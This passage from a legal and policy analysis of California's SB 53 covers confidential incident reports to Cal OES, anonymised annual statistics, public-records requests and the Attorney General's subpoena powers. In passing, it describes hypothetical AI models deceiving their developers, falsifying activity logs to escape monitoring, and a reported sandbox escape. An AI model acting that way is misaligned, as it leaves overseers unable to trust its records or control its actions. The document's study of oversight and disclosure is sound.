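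Redaction counts are more useful for comparing successive editions of the same report. If one edition of a Risk Report had two redactions and the next had thirty, readers would have good reason to ask what changed, especially if most of the new ones were in a single chapter. A marked redaction also gives an investigator something specific to request, because SB 53 requires the company to keep the redacted text. An investigator looking into an unmarked omission would have to guess what was missing, and the company may never have written it down.

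## Reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and what the state does with the reports

Developers can also leave a lot out of their confidential reports to Cal OES, because SB 53 requires them to contain little. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, governs what an incident report contains, who may see it and what the state must disclose about it each year.

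### What an incident report contains and when it is due

A report of a critical safety incident has four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list does not include the model's name, the number of people hurt, or what the developer did to stop the incident. A report of three or four sentences could comply. The second item probably takes the most care, because the developer has to explain how the event fits the definition. If a model deceived its developer, for example, the developer must explain why the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which comes close to admitting that its controls failed.

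Members of the public report the same four items, though an outsider will rarely know whether an incident involved internal use. Cal OES must review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public.

A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. If thieves take a model's weights in March and the company learns in May that someone was injured as a result, the 15 days most naturally start in May, because a theft that injures nobody isn't a critical safety incident. The discovery date is harder to determine when the incident involves deception by a model. A company might notice suspicious log entries in a day but need a month to establish that the model was hiding its actions. If "discovering" means reaching a firm conclusion, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. A cautious developer would file once it had strong evidence and correct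 the report later. SB 53 allows amended reports but doesn't require them, so the state may never receive the results of an investigation that was unfinished on day 15.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires the developer to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but it doesn't list what the notice must include. It also makes the 15-day reporting duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a developer might argue that the early notice replaces the later report. That reading would leave Cal OES uninformed about the most urgent incidents, and a court would probably reject it.

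All frontier developers have these reporting duties, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that filing a report doesn't inform the public. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but once a developer has reported a critical safety incident to Cal OES, SB 53 doesn't require it to tell its customers or anyone else.

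### Summaries of internal use

SB 53 lets a large frontier developer send its internal-use summaries on "another reasonable schedule" instead of every three months, and doesn't require Cal OES to approve that schedule. A company could argue that reporting twice a year is reasonable because its models change slowly. That argument would be weak if the company started using a stronger model internally every few weeks.

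The duty is to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter could say it had nothing to summarize. But skipping assessments could breach the company's own framework, which it must follow and which must describe how it assesses this kind of risk.

SB 53 doesn't list what the summaries must contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers a list. It recommends a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument for why that use is safe. Reports can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. The guide also distinguishes information suited to the public from information suited to a regulator, and its indicators of insider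 threats (the danger that staff will misuse a model) are meant mainly for confidential submission. A company that followed this advice would send Cal OES details that it left out of its public documents.

Cal OES might not examine those details closely. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports from developers. It must also protect the internal-use summaries, but it has no duty to review them.

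### The portal and confidential material

Cal OES had no official reporting system when Today's General Counsel published *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and its website gave only contact details for reports. Cal OES has since opened its secure portal.

On the brief page that links to the portal, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to "confidentially submit" the two kinds of report, quotes the three-month rule and links to the bill. The page has no instructions on marking passages as confidential.

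The CPRA exemption covers each report as a whole, so a developer doesn't need to mark anything to keep a report exempt. Marking trade secrets would still help officials who later decide whether to share a report or what to say about it publicly, because they have to consider trade secrets and an emergency-management official may not recognise one. A developer could put its trade secrets in a separate paragraph, label them, and explain in a sentence what a rival would gain from each.

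SB 53 gives developers no express right to redact the incident reports they file with Cal OES, but a developer seldom needs one. It can write "one of our models" instead of the model's name, because the name isn't among the four required items. It must still include enough detail for Cal OES to see why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, because those reasons are the second required item.

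Companies also have to submit their reports through the right form. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions, and it collected comments on them through a separate form until June 2026. On that form's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department tells people not to submit confidential or proprietary information and reserves the right to publish every response with the submitter's name. It directs anyone with an incident or an internal-use summary to Cal OES. If a company described an incident in its comments on the definitions, the department could publish the details.

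Cal OES may eventually receive fewer incident reports. SB 53 lets it designate federal rules whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow a designated rule complies with California's incident-reporting section as long as it follows that rule. The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so Cal OES could designate a rule that leaves it without that developer's incident reports. The developer would still have to send Cal OES internal-use summaries, because a different section requires them.

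### Who may read the reports

Cal OES must "take all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports related to internal use, so that only personnel with a specific need to know can see them, and to protect the reports from unauthorised access. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of Cal OES that by law also includes representatives of other organisations, such as the Attorney General's office and the FBI. Under the need-to-know rule, membership of the center shouldn't be enough to open a company's summary.

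The rule covers "any reports related to internal use", a broader category than the summaries. If a developer answers yes to the fourth item in an incident report, that report also relates to internal use and arguably needs the same protection. Cal OES could argue that the rule applies only to summaries because it appears in the subdivision on them. Treating both kinds of report alike would be safer, because an account of how an internal model evaded its monitors could be as sensitive as any quarterly summary. SB 53 has no special access rule for other incident reports, although the state's general information-security policies still apply.

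Before passing incident reports or covered employee reports to others in government, Cal OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. This wording doesn't give the developer a veto, so an official who recognises that a report contains a trade secret could still send it because another agency needs to act on it. SB 53 doesn't require officials to notify the developer first, hear its objections or impose conditions on the recipient.

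An official could often reduce the risk by sending less information. A legislative committee that wants to know whether models are deceiving their developers probably doesn't need the name of the monitoring tool that failed, but a federal agency trying to protect other companies from the same attack might need it.

Cal OES's power to share reports doesn't expressly cover internal-use summaries. Suppose a summary reveals that a company's unreleased model can design a working pathogen and that the company's controls are poor. Nobody has been hurt, so there may be no critical safety incident to report. Cal OES has no express authority to send the summary to the Legislature or to a federal agency that could help. It might argue that an outside expert counts as "personnel with a specific need to know", but lawmakers expressly allowed sharing for the two other kinds of report, so they probably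 meant to treat summaries differently. The case for informing the Governor is somewhat stronger, because Cal OES is part of the Governor's office. Cal OES could also ask the developer to agree to wider sharing.

Officials will first have to notice that a report is urgent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list triage of incident information among the design choices California is still making. Michael Chen, who helped write their study, now works at Cal OES.

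### The annual reports

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of the reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gives the due date as 1 January each year and shows no reports filed yet. SB 53 doesn't expressly require publication, but Cal OES posts such documents on its *Reports to the Legislature* web page.

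The report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. The total could therefore omit a real incident reported by a member of the public if Cal OES chose not to review it. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything another law forbids it to disclose.

SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized" or specify whose identity Cal OES must protect. The word most naturally covers the developer as well as any individuals, since a report that named the developer but not its staff would still identify who filed it.

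The Attorney General must also produce an anonymised and aggregated annual report, starting in 2027, on the reports that covered employees make. The same exclusions apply, and the Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality. The annual report covers only complaints the Attorney General has reviewed, so a danger that an employee raises with a manager or a federal agency won't appear in it unless the complaint also reaches the Attorney General.

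The bill split reporting between two offices late in the legislative process. In July 2025, it still had the Attorney General running incident reporting, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Each of the two reports covers a smaller set of numbers than a single report would, which makes it harder to keep a company anonymous.

The first incident report may contain very few cases, or none. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Pho reported in Mission Local. A total of zero would identify nobody, but it wouldn't show whether developers are complying, because it could mean that no incident met the definition or that a developer failed to report one. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity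 incident at AI companies.

### How an anonymous report can identify a company

Suppose that in 2028 there are five large frontier developers: Tamarack, Alder, Buckthorn, Cypress and Hawthorn, all invented. In April thieves take the weights of one of Alder's models, and somebody dies as a result. In August a model that Tamarack uses internally falsifies its own activity logs to escape monitoring. Both companies report on time, and Cal OES drafts this table for its annual report:

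| Category | Quarter | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, with death or injury | Second | No |
| Deception of the developer | Third | Yes |

Newspapers have already covered the death and named Alder, so nobody needs the first row to identify the company. The second row, however, could identify Tamarack. In August several Tamarack employees complained online that the company had switched off its newest internal model for two weeks, and none of the other four companies visibly paused a model that quarter.

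A reader can estimate how much this clue reveals. Assume that a company has an 80% chance of a visible pause in a quarter when one of its models deceives it, and a 5% chance in any other quarter, for ordinary reasons such as maintenance. Tamarack's pause is then 16 times as likely if the incident happened there (80 divided by 5). For each of the other companies, the lack of a pause is only about 0.21 times as likely if the incident happened there (20 divided by 95). If the reader began by suspecting all five equally, the probability that the company is Tamarack is now:

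16 ÷ (16 + 4 × 0.21) ≈ 95%

Cal OES has published no name and no trade secret, yet the reader can be nearly certain which company lost control of its monitoring.

Removing the quarter makes Tamarack much harder to identify. Suppose Buckthorn also paused a model in the first quarter and Cypress paused one in the fourth. If the report gives only the year of the deception, 2028, and the reader thinks each quarter is equally likely, any of the three pauses could match, and the probability that the report is about Tamarack falls to about 32%. This depends on luck, because removing the quarter would have protected Tamarack much less if no other company had paused a model that year.

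Cal OES has several other ways to protect the company:

| Method | What readers would see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the quarter | One theft and one deception in 2028 | Fails if only one company had a visible disruption that year |
| Merge the categories | Two incidents in 2028 | Readers can't tell theft from deception |
| Hide small numbers | "Fewer than five" in each category | Zero and four look the same |
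| Combine several years | Category totals for 2026 to 2028 | Readers may wait years to learn of a new kind of failure |
| Add random error | A number near two | The error may be as large as the number |

Statistical agencies often hide small numbers in health data, where most figures in a table are large and only a few need protection. With two incidents in total, the same practice would hide every category. Cal OES would also have to check the totals, because if it hid the deception figure but published the total and the theft figure, anyone could find the missing number by subtraction.

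Adding random error to the counts is even less suitable. One common method would typically change the published number by one or two. That hardly matters for a count of 10,000, but a count of two could be published as zero, and legislators deciding whether to change the law need to know whether any incident occurred.

A reasonable compromise would be for Cal OES to publish the exact total each year and withhold the category breakdown until it can publish several years' worth together. It could also describe the lesson from an incident without giving the date or setting. For example, "Store activity logs where the model cannot edit them" would be useful to all five companies and reveal little about which one had the incident. Legislators who need more detail could ask Cal OES to use its power to share the underlying report with them, so coarser public figures wouldn't necessarily leave them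 uninformed.

Cal OES could publish more about incidents without identifying the companies involved if developers had to report more kinds of incident. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. His office announced the resulting proposals, which included expanded incident reporting, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). With forty incidents a year instead of two, Cal OES could publish many more details before any entry could be traced to one company, although an incident in a rare category could still be traceable.

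### What aviation and crash reports do differently

Other industries have long collected reports of dangerous events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to work out how a US incident reporting system for AI might operate. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, has proposed a voluntary AI incident hub modelled partly on aviation's confidential reporting system.

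NASA has run that system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a hazard or mistake, usually one that hurt nobody. NASA's analysts may call the person for more information. They then remove the names of people and companies, make dates and times less exact, and add the account to a database that anyone can search. If the hazard is still present, they can alert the FAA or the airport without revealing who reported it.

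People file aviation safety reports because the system protects them. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, except for accidents and crimes, and it usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation that the person reports within ten days. NASA, which receives the reports, has no power to punish pilots. Cal OES can't sue a developer for SB 53's penalties either, but the Attorney General can, and is also expected to handle incident reports under the law. SB 53 doesn't guarantee that a report won't be used against the company that filed it. If an incident shows that a developer ignored its own framework, the report could help prove the violation, which gives the company's lawyer a reason to put little detail in the "short and plain statement" of the incident.

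Cal OES could not simply copy NASA's aviation safety database. Aviation workers send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, so it is hard to identify a pilot who landed on the wrong runway in a given month. With five developers, any engineer who had worked with the tools described in a report might recognise an account of how a model escaped its monitors, even without a name or a date.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes almost the opposite approach to crashes involving automated vehicles. Under an order first issued in 2021, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes, and NHTSA publishes the data with the company's name, the month and the location. But a company may claim confidentiality for three parts of the form: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened.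 For years Tesla claimed confidentiality for its narratives, while Waymo generally did not. Without the narratives, readers often couldn't tell whether Tesla's software had caused a reported crash.

When *The Washington Post* sued for the missing information, Tesla argued in 2025 that rivals could use it to judge how well different versions of its technology performed. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a detailed incident report. NHTSA's form at least shows when a company claims confidentiality and limits the claim to particular fields. A labelled field for trade secrets would also suit SB 53's incident reports. Officials could then see which details the developer wanted to protect and would know this before passing a report to another agency.

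## Requesting these records under the California Public Records Act

A journalist who wants more than the annual totals can ask Cal OES for the reports themselves under the CPRA, but Cal OES will almost certainly refuse, because SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employee reports from that act. The exemption does not mention the other records that officials create or receive while running the system, such as contracts, staff instructions and letters from developers, so a request for those has a much better chance.

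### How a request works

Anyone can request records without giving a reason, including a company that wants to learn about a rival. The request must reasonably describe an identifiable record, and the agency must help a requester whose description is too vague. Agencies can charge for copies, but generally not for the time staff spend searching. Copies typically cost 10 to 50 cents a page, according to CalMatters' *Fierce opposition tanks plan to restrict access to California government records* (2026).

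The agency has 10 days from receipt of the request to decide whether it holds records that it must disclose (Counsel Stack, *California § 7922.535*). It must then promptly tell the requester its decision and reasons, and estimate when any records will be available. In "unusual circumstances" it can take up to 14 more days. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1821 (Pacheco)* (2026) lists six such circumstances, including a very large request, a cyberattack on the agency and a need to consult another agency with a substantial interest in the request. Cal OES could plausibly say it needs to consult the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. Both periods are in calendar days until the end of 2026 and in business days after that.

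The deadline applies only to the agency's answer. The First Amendment Coalition quotes a 1997 appeals court decision, *Motorola v. Department of General Services*, in which the court noted that the CPRA "does not specify when records must be produced". The agency must act promptly, but a requester may wait months for a large set of emails.

If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. An agency that refuses a written request must do so in writing and name the person responsible. In *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that the CPRA does not require an agency to list the documents it is withholding, so the agency doesn't have to supply anything like a Vaughn index at this stage.

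A requester who disagrees with an agency's decision to withhold records can go straight to a superior court, where the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. The judge may read the disputed records in private. If the requester wins, the agency pays the requester's legal fees. A requester who loses has to pay the agency's fees only if the case was clearly frivolous. The losing side usually has 20 days to ask a court of appeal to review the decision.

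### What an agency must normally prove

In 2004, California's voters amended the state constitution to include a right of access to government records. Courts must read a law broadly if it furthers that right and narrowly if it limits the right. The Legislature must support any new limit with findings that identify the interest the limit protects and the need to protect that interest.

SB 53 includes a one-sentence finding by the California Legislature that disclosing the contents of the three kinds of report "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

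Under the CPRA's ordinary rules, an agency could not withhold a whole report for that reason alone. In *CBS v. Block* (1986), CBS asked the Los Angeles County sheriff for concealed-weapon licence applications. The sheriff argued that releasing them could endanger licence holders. The California Supreme Court ordered the sheriff to release the applications with some private details removed, because a mere possibility of danger didn't clearly outweigh the public's interest in how the sheriff granted licences.

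*Block* applied the CPRA's general balancing test, which lets an agency withhold a record only if, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure. Without SB 53's exemption, Cal OES would have to meet that test for each report or find a more specific exemption.

One possible exemption is the trade-secret privilege in section 1060 of the Evidence Code, which the CPRA incorporates. It defines a trade secret in essentially the same way as the definition a developer applies when redacting a framework. The owner of a secret can refuse to disclose it and prevent others from disclosing it, unless the privilege would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". That condition can defeat a claim about safety information. In *Uribe v. Howie* (1971), a farmworker asked Riverside County for reports of pesticide spraying, and the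 spraying companies claimed trade-secret protection. A state appeals court ruled for the farmworker, giving heavy weight to the public interest in studying how the pesticides affected people.

The CPRA also exempts records of complaints to and investigations by certain bodies, including the Attorney General, the police and Cal OES. An incident report that prompted an investigation might therefore have been exempt even without SB 53. A routine internal-use summary probably would not have been, because a company files it whether or not anyone suspects a violation.

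### How Waymo fought a request

Waymo, the self-driving car company, had to defend its secrets under these ordinary rules. It had applied to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its vehicles and answered the department's follow-up questions. Someone then requested the application and related correspondence.

The DMV let Waymo propose redactions and sent the requester the redacted version. When the requester objected, the DMV told Waymo that it would release the full text unless the company obtained a court order. Waymo sued the DMV in Sacramento in January 2022. The disputed passages described how the company responded to emergencies, what it would do if a car drove somewhere it shouldn't, and how its cars handled San Francisco's tunnels and steep hills. Waymo argued that rivals could use these details to improve their own vehicles. The requester could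 argue that residents would also want to know these details about a driverless car.

The next month, the court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret while the case continued. The order didn't finally decide whether each passage is a trade secret, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Waymo won, but it had to identify the sensitive passages, hire lawyers and persuade a judge, and the rest of the file was already public. An AI developer that files an incident report under SB 53 doesn't have to do any of this, because the entire report is exempt from the CPRA. Neither Cal OES nor a judge has to weigh the public's interest in reading the report, and a requester can't rely on the duty to release separable parts.

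The constitution's narrow-reading rule can't change that result, since the exemption plainly covers all three kinds of report. The rule is more useful for records the exemption doesn't clearly describe. A requester could argue that one sentence of findings is not enough to justify exempting every page, but the constitution requires findings without saying how detailed they must be.

### Records outside the exemption

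SB 53 exempts only the three kinds of report. Cal OES would need another reason to withhold the following records.

| Record | Other exemption that may apply | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES guidance for developers or staff | Security procedures, including those of Cal OES | How much of a manual describes security rather than ordinary administration |
| Contracts for the portal or for outside experts | The contractor's trade secrets; information that would help someone attack a state computer system | Whether technical specifications would help an attacker; the total price should be public |
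| Budgets and staffing requests | Drafts and internal deliberations | Whether Cal OES records its SB 53 spending separately |
| Staff emails | Drafts, legal advice, internal deliberations, the Governor's correspondence | Whether an email that summarises an exempt report is exempt too |
| Letters setting a reporting schedule | Trade secrets | Whether a letter counts as part of a "report of assessments" |
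| Counts of reports | The general balancing test | Whether a record of the count exists, and whether a small number identifies a company |
| Copies passed to other bodies | Depends on who holds the copy | Whether the exemption still applies there |

**Staff emails** will probably cause the most disputes. The California Supreme Court held in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017) that emails about public business are public records, even in an employee's personal account. Suppose a Cal OES analyst writes to a colleague, "Tamarack says its model falsified its logs. Do we have anyone who can check this?" The email isn't a report, so the exemption wouldn't cover it if read narrowly. But the exemption would protect little if agencies had to release every email that repeated a report's contents. A court would probably let Cal OES remove the first sentence under the balancing test. The second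 sentence should be easier to obtain because it reveals nothing about the incident, although Cal OES might argue that it reflects internal deliberations.

Cal OES could also try to claim an exemption that most agencies can't. The CPRA exempts correspondence of the Governor and the employees of the Governor's office, and state law places Cal OES within that office. If the exemption covered every email Cal OES sends, very little of its work would be open to the public. In *Times Mirror v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that "correspondence" did not cover the Governor's appointment calendars, but it let him withhold them under the balancing test because they could reveal how he made decisions.

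**Letters setting a schedule**, which developers send if they don't want to file internal-use summaries every three months, are better records to request. A letter that says "we will report each January and July" contains no assessment of risk. If it also says the company will begin using a new model internally in June, that sentence might be a trade secret, and Cal OES could remove it and release the rest. The letters would show which companies chose to report less often, information that may not be in their published frameworks.

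Requesting the number of reports raises a practical problem as well as a legal one, because Cal OES doesn't have to count them for a requester. If the portal can export a total, the requester can ask for the export, though the agency may charge for any programming the export requires. It is simpler to request an email or briefing that already mentions the number.

A list of companies that have filed incident reports would reveal that each of them had an incident. Cal OES would have a weak case for withholding a list of companies that have sent internal-use summaries, which would reveal much less because the law requires every large frontier developer to summarise its assessments. This second list would also help answer Bauer-Kahan's question about whether anyone is complying.

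**A developer's answers to follow-up questions** are less clearly exempt. Waymo's dispute involved such answers. SB 53 exempts an incident report submitted "pursuant to this section", and an amended report should qualify because the same section provides for it. An engineer's email answering a question from Cal OES might not qualify. A cautious developer would put the answer in an amended report and submit it through the portal.

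**Reports of lesser events** may also fall outside the exemption, which covers "a report of a critical safety incident". If a developer reports an event and Cal OES decides that it doesn't meet the definition, the document is arguably not a report of a critical safety incident. Cal OES could reply that people would stop reporting doubtful cases if their reports became public whenever they misjudged the definition. That is a sensible policy argument, but the rule that exemptions are read narrowly favours the requester.

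The same question arises for incidents involving less powerful models. SB 53 encourages developers to report these voluntarily, even though its definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models. An employee whose job doesn't involve safety risks isn't a covered employee, so that person's complaint to the Attorney General would need to fall under the exemption for complaints and investigations to be protected from disclosure.

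### Copies held by other bodies

The exemption is defined by the type of record, not by which office holds it, so if Cal OES sends an incident report to the state's public health department, the department's copy is probably exempt too. A memo the department writes in response is a separate record.

The CPRA doesn't apply to the Legislature, which has its own Legislative Open Records Act. SB 53 exempts the reports from the CPRA but doesn't mention the legislative act, so a requester could ask the Legislature for a report that Cal OES had sent to a committee. The Legislature could rely on its own exemptions, which protect much of its members' correspondence. It could also reasonably argue that lawmakers never meant to make a report public at the Legislature while protecting it at Cal OES, though the text doesn't settle the question.

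FOIA covers a copy held by a federal agency, and a state exemption does not bind that agency. The agency would probably cite FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information if the report came from a company, or its exemption for law-enforcement records. It would have to justify its redactions under federal rules and release any part it could reasonably separate from the exempt material.

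Local police may be the most useful source after an incident that puts lives at risk. A sheriff who receives a developer's 24-hour notice can usually withhold investigative files. But California law requires police to disclose the time, substance and location of complaints and requests for assistance, unless disclosure would endanger someone or the investigation. If a developer's notice counts as one of these, which it might, a reporter could obtain a short description of the event even though Cal OES withholds the full report.

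### Exemptions, bans and privileges

An exemption normally lets an agency withhold a record but doesn't forbid the agency to release it. The Senate Judiciary Committee distinguishes records that agencies may withhold from records that the law prohibits them from disclosing. SB 53 provides only that the reports "are exempt" from the CPRA, which reads like permission to withhold them.

Suppose Cal OES wants to publish Alder's report of its stolen weights because newspapers have already covered the theft and the death. Alder could sue to stop it, as Waymo did. But in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a state appeals court allowed such suits only where the law forbids disclosure, not where it merely lets the agency refuse. Alder would need to point to a trade secret or some other legal bar, because the exemption alone probably wouldn't be enough.

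Tamarack would have a stronger case if Cal OES tried to publish its internal-use summary, because publication would break SB 53's need-to-know rule.

On its portal page, Cal OES invites people to submit both kinds of report "confidentially", but that invitation can't exempt other documents from disclosure. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a city had promised a waste company that its financial data would stay confidential. A state appeals court ordered disclosure anyway, because an agency can't make a public record private by promising secrecy.

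A privilege, unlike an exemption from the CPRA, can protect a document in a lawsuit. If the family of the person who died sued Alder, their lawyers could demand the incident report from the company or subpoena it from Cal OES. SB 53 wouldn't stop them, since it exempts the report only from the CPRA. Alder could claim the trade-secret privilege, and Cal OES could claim the privilege for official information, which generally requires a judge to weigh the need for secrecy against the interests of justice. The judge might give the family the report but forbid them to share it.

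An agency can also waive an exemption. Under the CPRA, an agency that discloses an exempt record to one member of the public generally can't withhold it from others. If Cal OES gave Alder's report to one reporter, other reporters could demand it too. Cal OES would have a weak argument that a report exempt from the whole CPRA is also exempt from its waiver rule, because that rule deals specifically with records that are otherwise exempt.

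Sharing a report with another government agency doesn't waive the exemption if that agency agrees to keep the report confidential, so Cal OES should get that agreement before sending it. An accidental release may not waive the exemption either. In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a city hadn't waived its legal privileges by mistakenly releasing documents in response to a CPRA request.

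If Alder itself describes the theft in a blog post, it can no longer claim that the published details are trade secrets. Cal OES can still withhold the report, because the exemption belongs to the state and the company can't waive it. The company's consent would, however, remove an official's main reason for hesitating to release it.

### A model request

This request avoids the exempt reports and asks for records that should show how well the system is working.

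> To: Public Records Coordinator, California Governor's Office of Emergency Services
>
> Under the California Public Records Act (Government Code section 7920.000 and following), please send me electronic copies of these records, dated from 29 September 2025 to the day you receive this request:
>
> 1. Letters, emails or portal messages in which a large frontier developer set or changed its schedule for sending summaries under Business and Professions Code section 22757.12(d).
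> 2. Any record stating how many of those summaries, or how many critical safety incident reports, your office has received. If the TFAIA Portal can export these totals, please tell me the cost before preparing the export.
> 3. Instructions, review criteria and training materials for staff of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center who handle portal submissions.
> 4. The contract for the TFAIA Portal, with its amendments, and any budget request for staff to review submissions.
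> 5. Emails between your office and OpenAI, from 1 July to 30 September 2026, about whether the attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident.
>
> I am not asking for the text of any report that section 22757.13(f) exempts. If a record quotes such a report, please remove the quotation and send the rest. Please treat each item separately and send records as they become available. Please identify the exemption for each item you withhold in whole or in part.

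Cal OES abbreviates the act as "TFAIA." The records are easier to find if the request uses the agency's own name for the portal and names the unit that runs it. The Government Code section number comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021), which renumbered the CPRA. Older templates cite the previous section numbers, beginning with 6250.

Items 1 and 4 are the most likely to succeed. Item 2 may produce only the total number of summaries, but even a total of zero would be newsworthy. For item 3, Cal OES will probably redact the access controls but should release the criteria for deciding which reports are urgent.

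Item 5 is the hardest to obtain and perhaps the most interesting. Pho reported that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Cal OES would struggle to defend that position while withholding OpenAI's emails as reports of a critical safety incident. It could still cite the exemption for investigations, especially since the Attorney General has sued OpenAI, or claim that the emails contain trade secrets. Requesting this item separately would keep a dispute over it from delaying the others.

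Any requests already made for SB 53 records have attracted little attention, and no published court decision appears to interpret the exemption. The first well-documented refusal will therefore help later requesters, particularly if Cal OES explains how it treats schedule letters and counts.

### The 2026 bill to restrict the CPRA

An early version of Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco's 2026 bill, AB 1821, could have made such requests much more expensive. That version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026), would have let agencies charge when a request took more than two hours of searching, or when one person's requests took more than ten hours in a month. Pacheco dropped those fees before the bill passed the Assembly.

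On 10 June she added broader restrictions in the Senate. Agencies could have charged $22 to $66 an hour to process requests for "commercial use", so 40 hours of reviewing emails would have cost $880 to $2,640. Journalists, academic institutions and government agencies would have been largely exempt, but a consultant studying AI companies for a client might have had to pay. An agency could also have asked a court to find that a requester had "malicious intent", and wouldn't have had to respond while the case was pending.

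Pacheco said she was targeting people who file huge requests for profit, including to train AI systems. According to CalMatters, a lobbyist for the state's counties told senators that surveyed public agencies had seen requests rise by nearly 50% in three years and the staff time needed to answer them rise by 56%. David Snyder, who directs the First Amendment Coalition, replied that agencies could already refuse unduly burdensome requests.

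After newspaper editorials and a coalition letter opposed the changes, Pacheco removed the fees and the court petitions on 25 June, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *FAC opposes AB 1821* (2026). FAC then became neutral, along with the ACLU's California lobbying arm, California Common Cause and the League of Women Voters of California. Dozens of other groups stayed opposed. Disability Rights California argued that even the longer deadlines would "normalize delay".

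The Legislature sent the reduced bill to Newsom at the end of August, according to Brechner News' *California extends time to respond to requests*. It became law on 30 September as Chapter 899 and, because it was not an urgency bill, takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Cal OES receives a request on Monday 5 April 2027, it will have until 19 April to answer instead of 15 April. With the longest extension, it will have until 7 May instead of 29 April.

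## Checking what was redacted

A CPRA request cannot produce the original wording of a redacted framework, because only the developer has it. Readers can see that text is missing and read the developer's explanation, but they can't tell whether the explanation is true. Only the Attorney General's investigators, the developer's own staff, and any outside assessors the developer has given access might be able to check it.

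### The Attorney General's subpoena power

SB 53 does not expressly entitle the Attorney General to unredacted copies, though SB 1047 would have. The office has to rely on its general investigative powers. Under Government Code section 11180 and the sections that follow, the Attorney General, as head of the California Department of Justice, may investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and subpoena documents and testimony.

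Investigators can subpoena a company without first filing a lawsuit or showing that it has probably broken the law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court compared this power to a grand jury's, which can investigate on suspicion alone or to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must still have authority to investigate the matter, describe what it wants clearly enough, and request reasonably relevant information. A demand for the full text of a framework, with any notes explaining the redactions, should easily meet those conditions. The company should still have the text, because it must keep it for five years.

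If the company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a superior court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. The company might invoke the Evidence Code's trade-secret privilege, but that objection is weak when the Attorney General is trying to find out whether the secret exists. State law makes it a misdemeanor for an official to disclose confidential business information obtained through such a subpoena, with a few exceptions such as court testimony.

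The same rule limits what the public learns. An investigator who found that Tamarack had blacked out a failed safety test could use the passage in court but couldn't post it online. The Attorney General could probably announce a conclusion, such as "we have read the full text and the redactions are justified", since that reveals nothing about Tamarack's business, but SB 53 doesn't require such an announcement.

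California officials may be unable to check a redaction if the text is actually classified. Federal law forbids a company from showing classified text to anyone who lacks a security clearance or a need to know, and a state subpoena can't override federal law.

Nobody is required to check other redactions. SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to review published frameworks, and judging whether the redacted text would help a competitor or a terrorist takes technical expertise. An investigator is most likely to ask for the text after a complaint or an accident.

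### Whether an unjustified redaction carries a penalty

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause doesn't mention redactions. Its closest wording covers a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", but the California Legislature did not define "compliant". Whether a bad redaction makes a document noncompliant probably depends on what the developer removed.

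If Tamarack had blacked out everything in its framework about securing model weights, the published framework would lack required content and would not comply with the law unless the redaction was necessary. A court would find it hard to rule otherwise, because developers could then avoid the law's requirements by redacting whatever they were required to publish.

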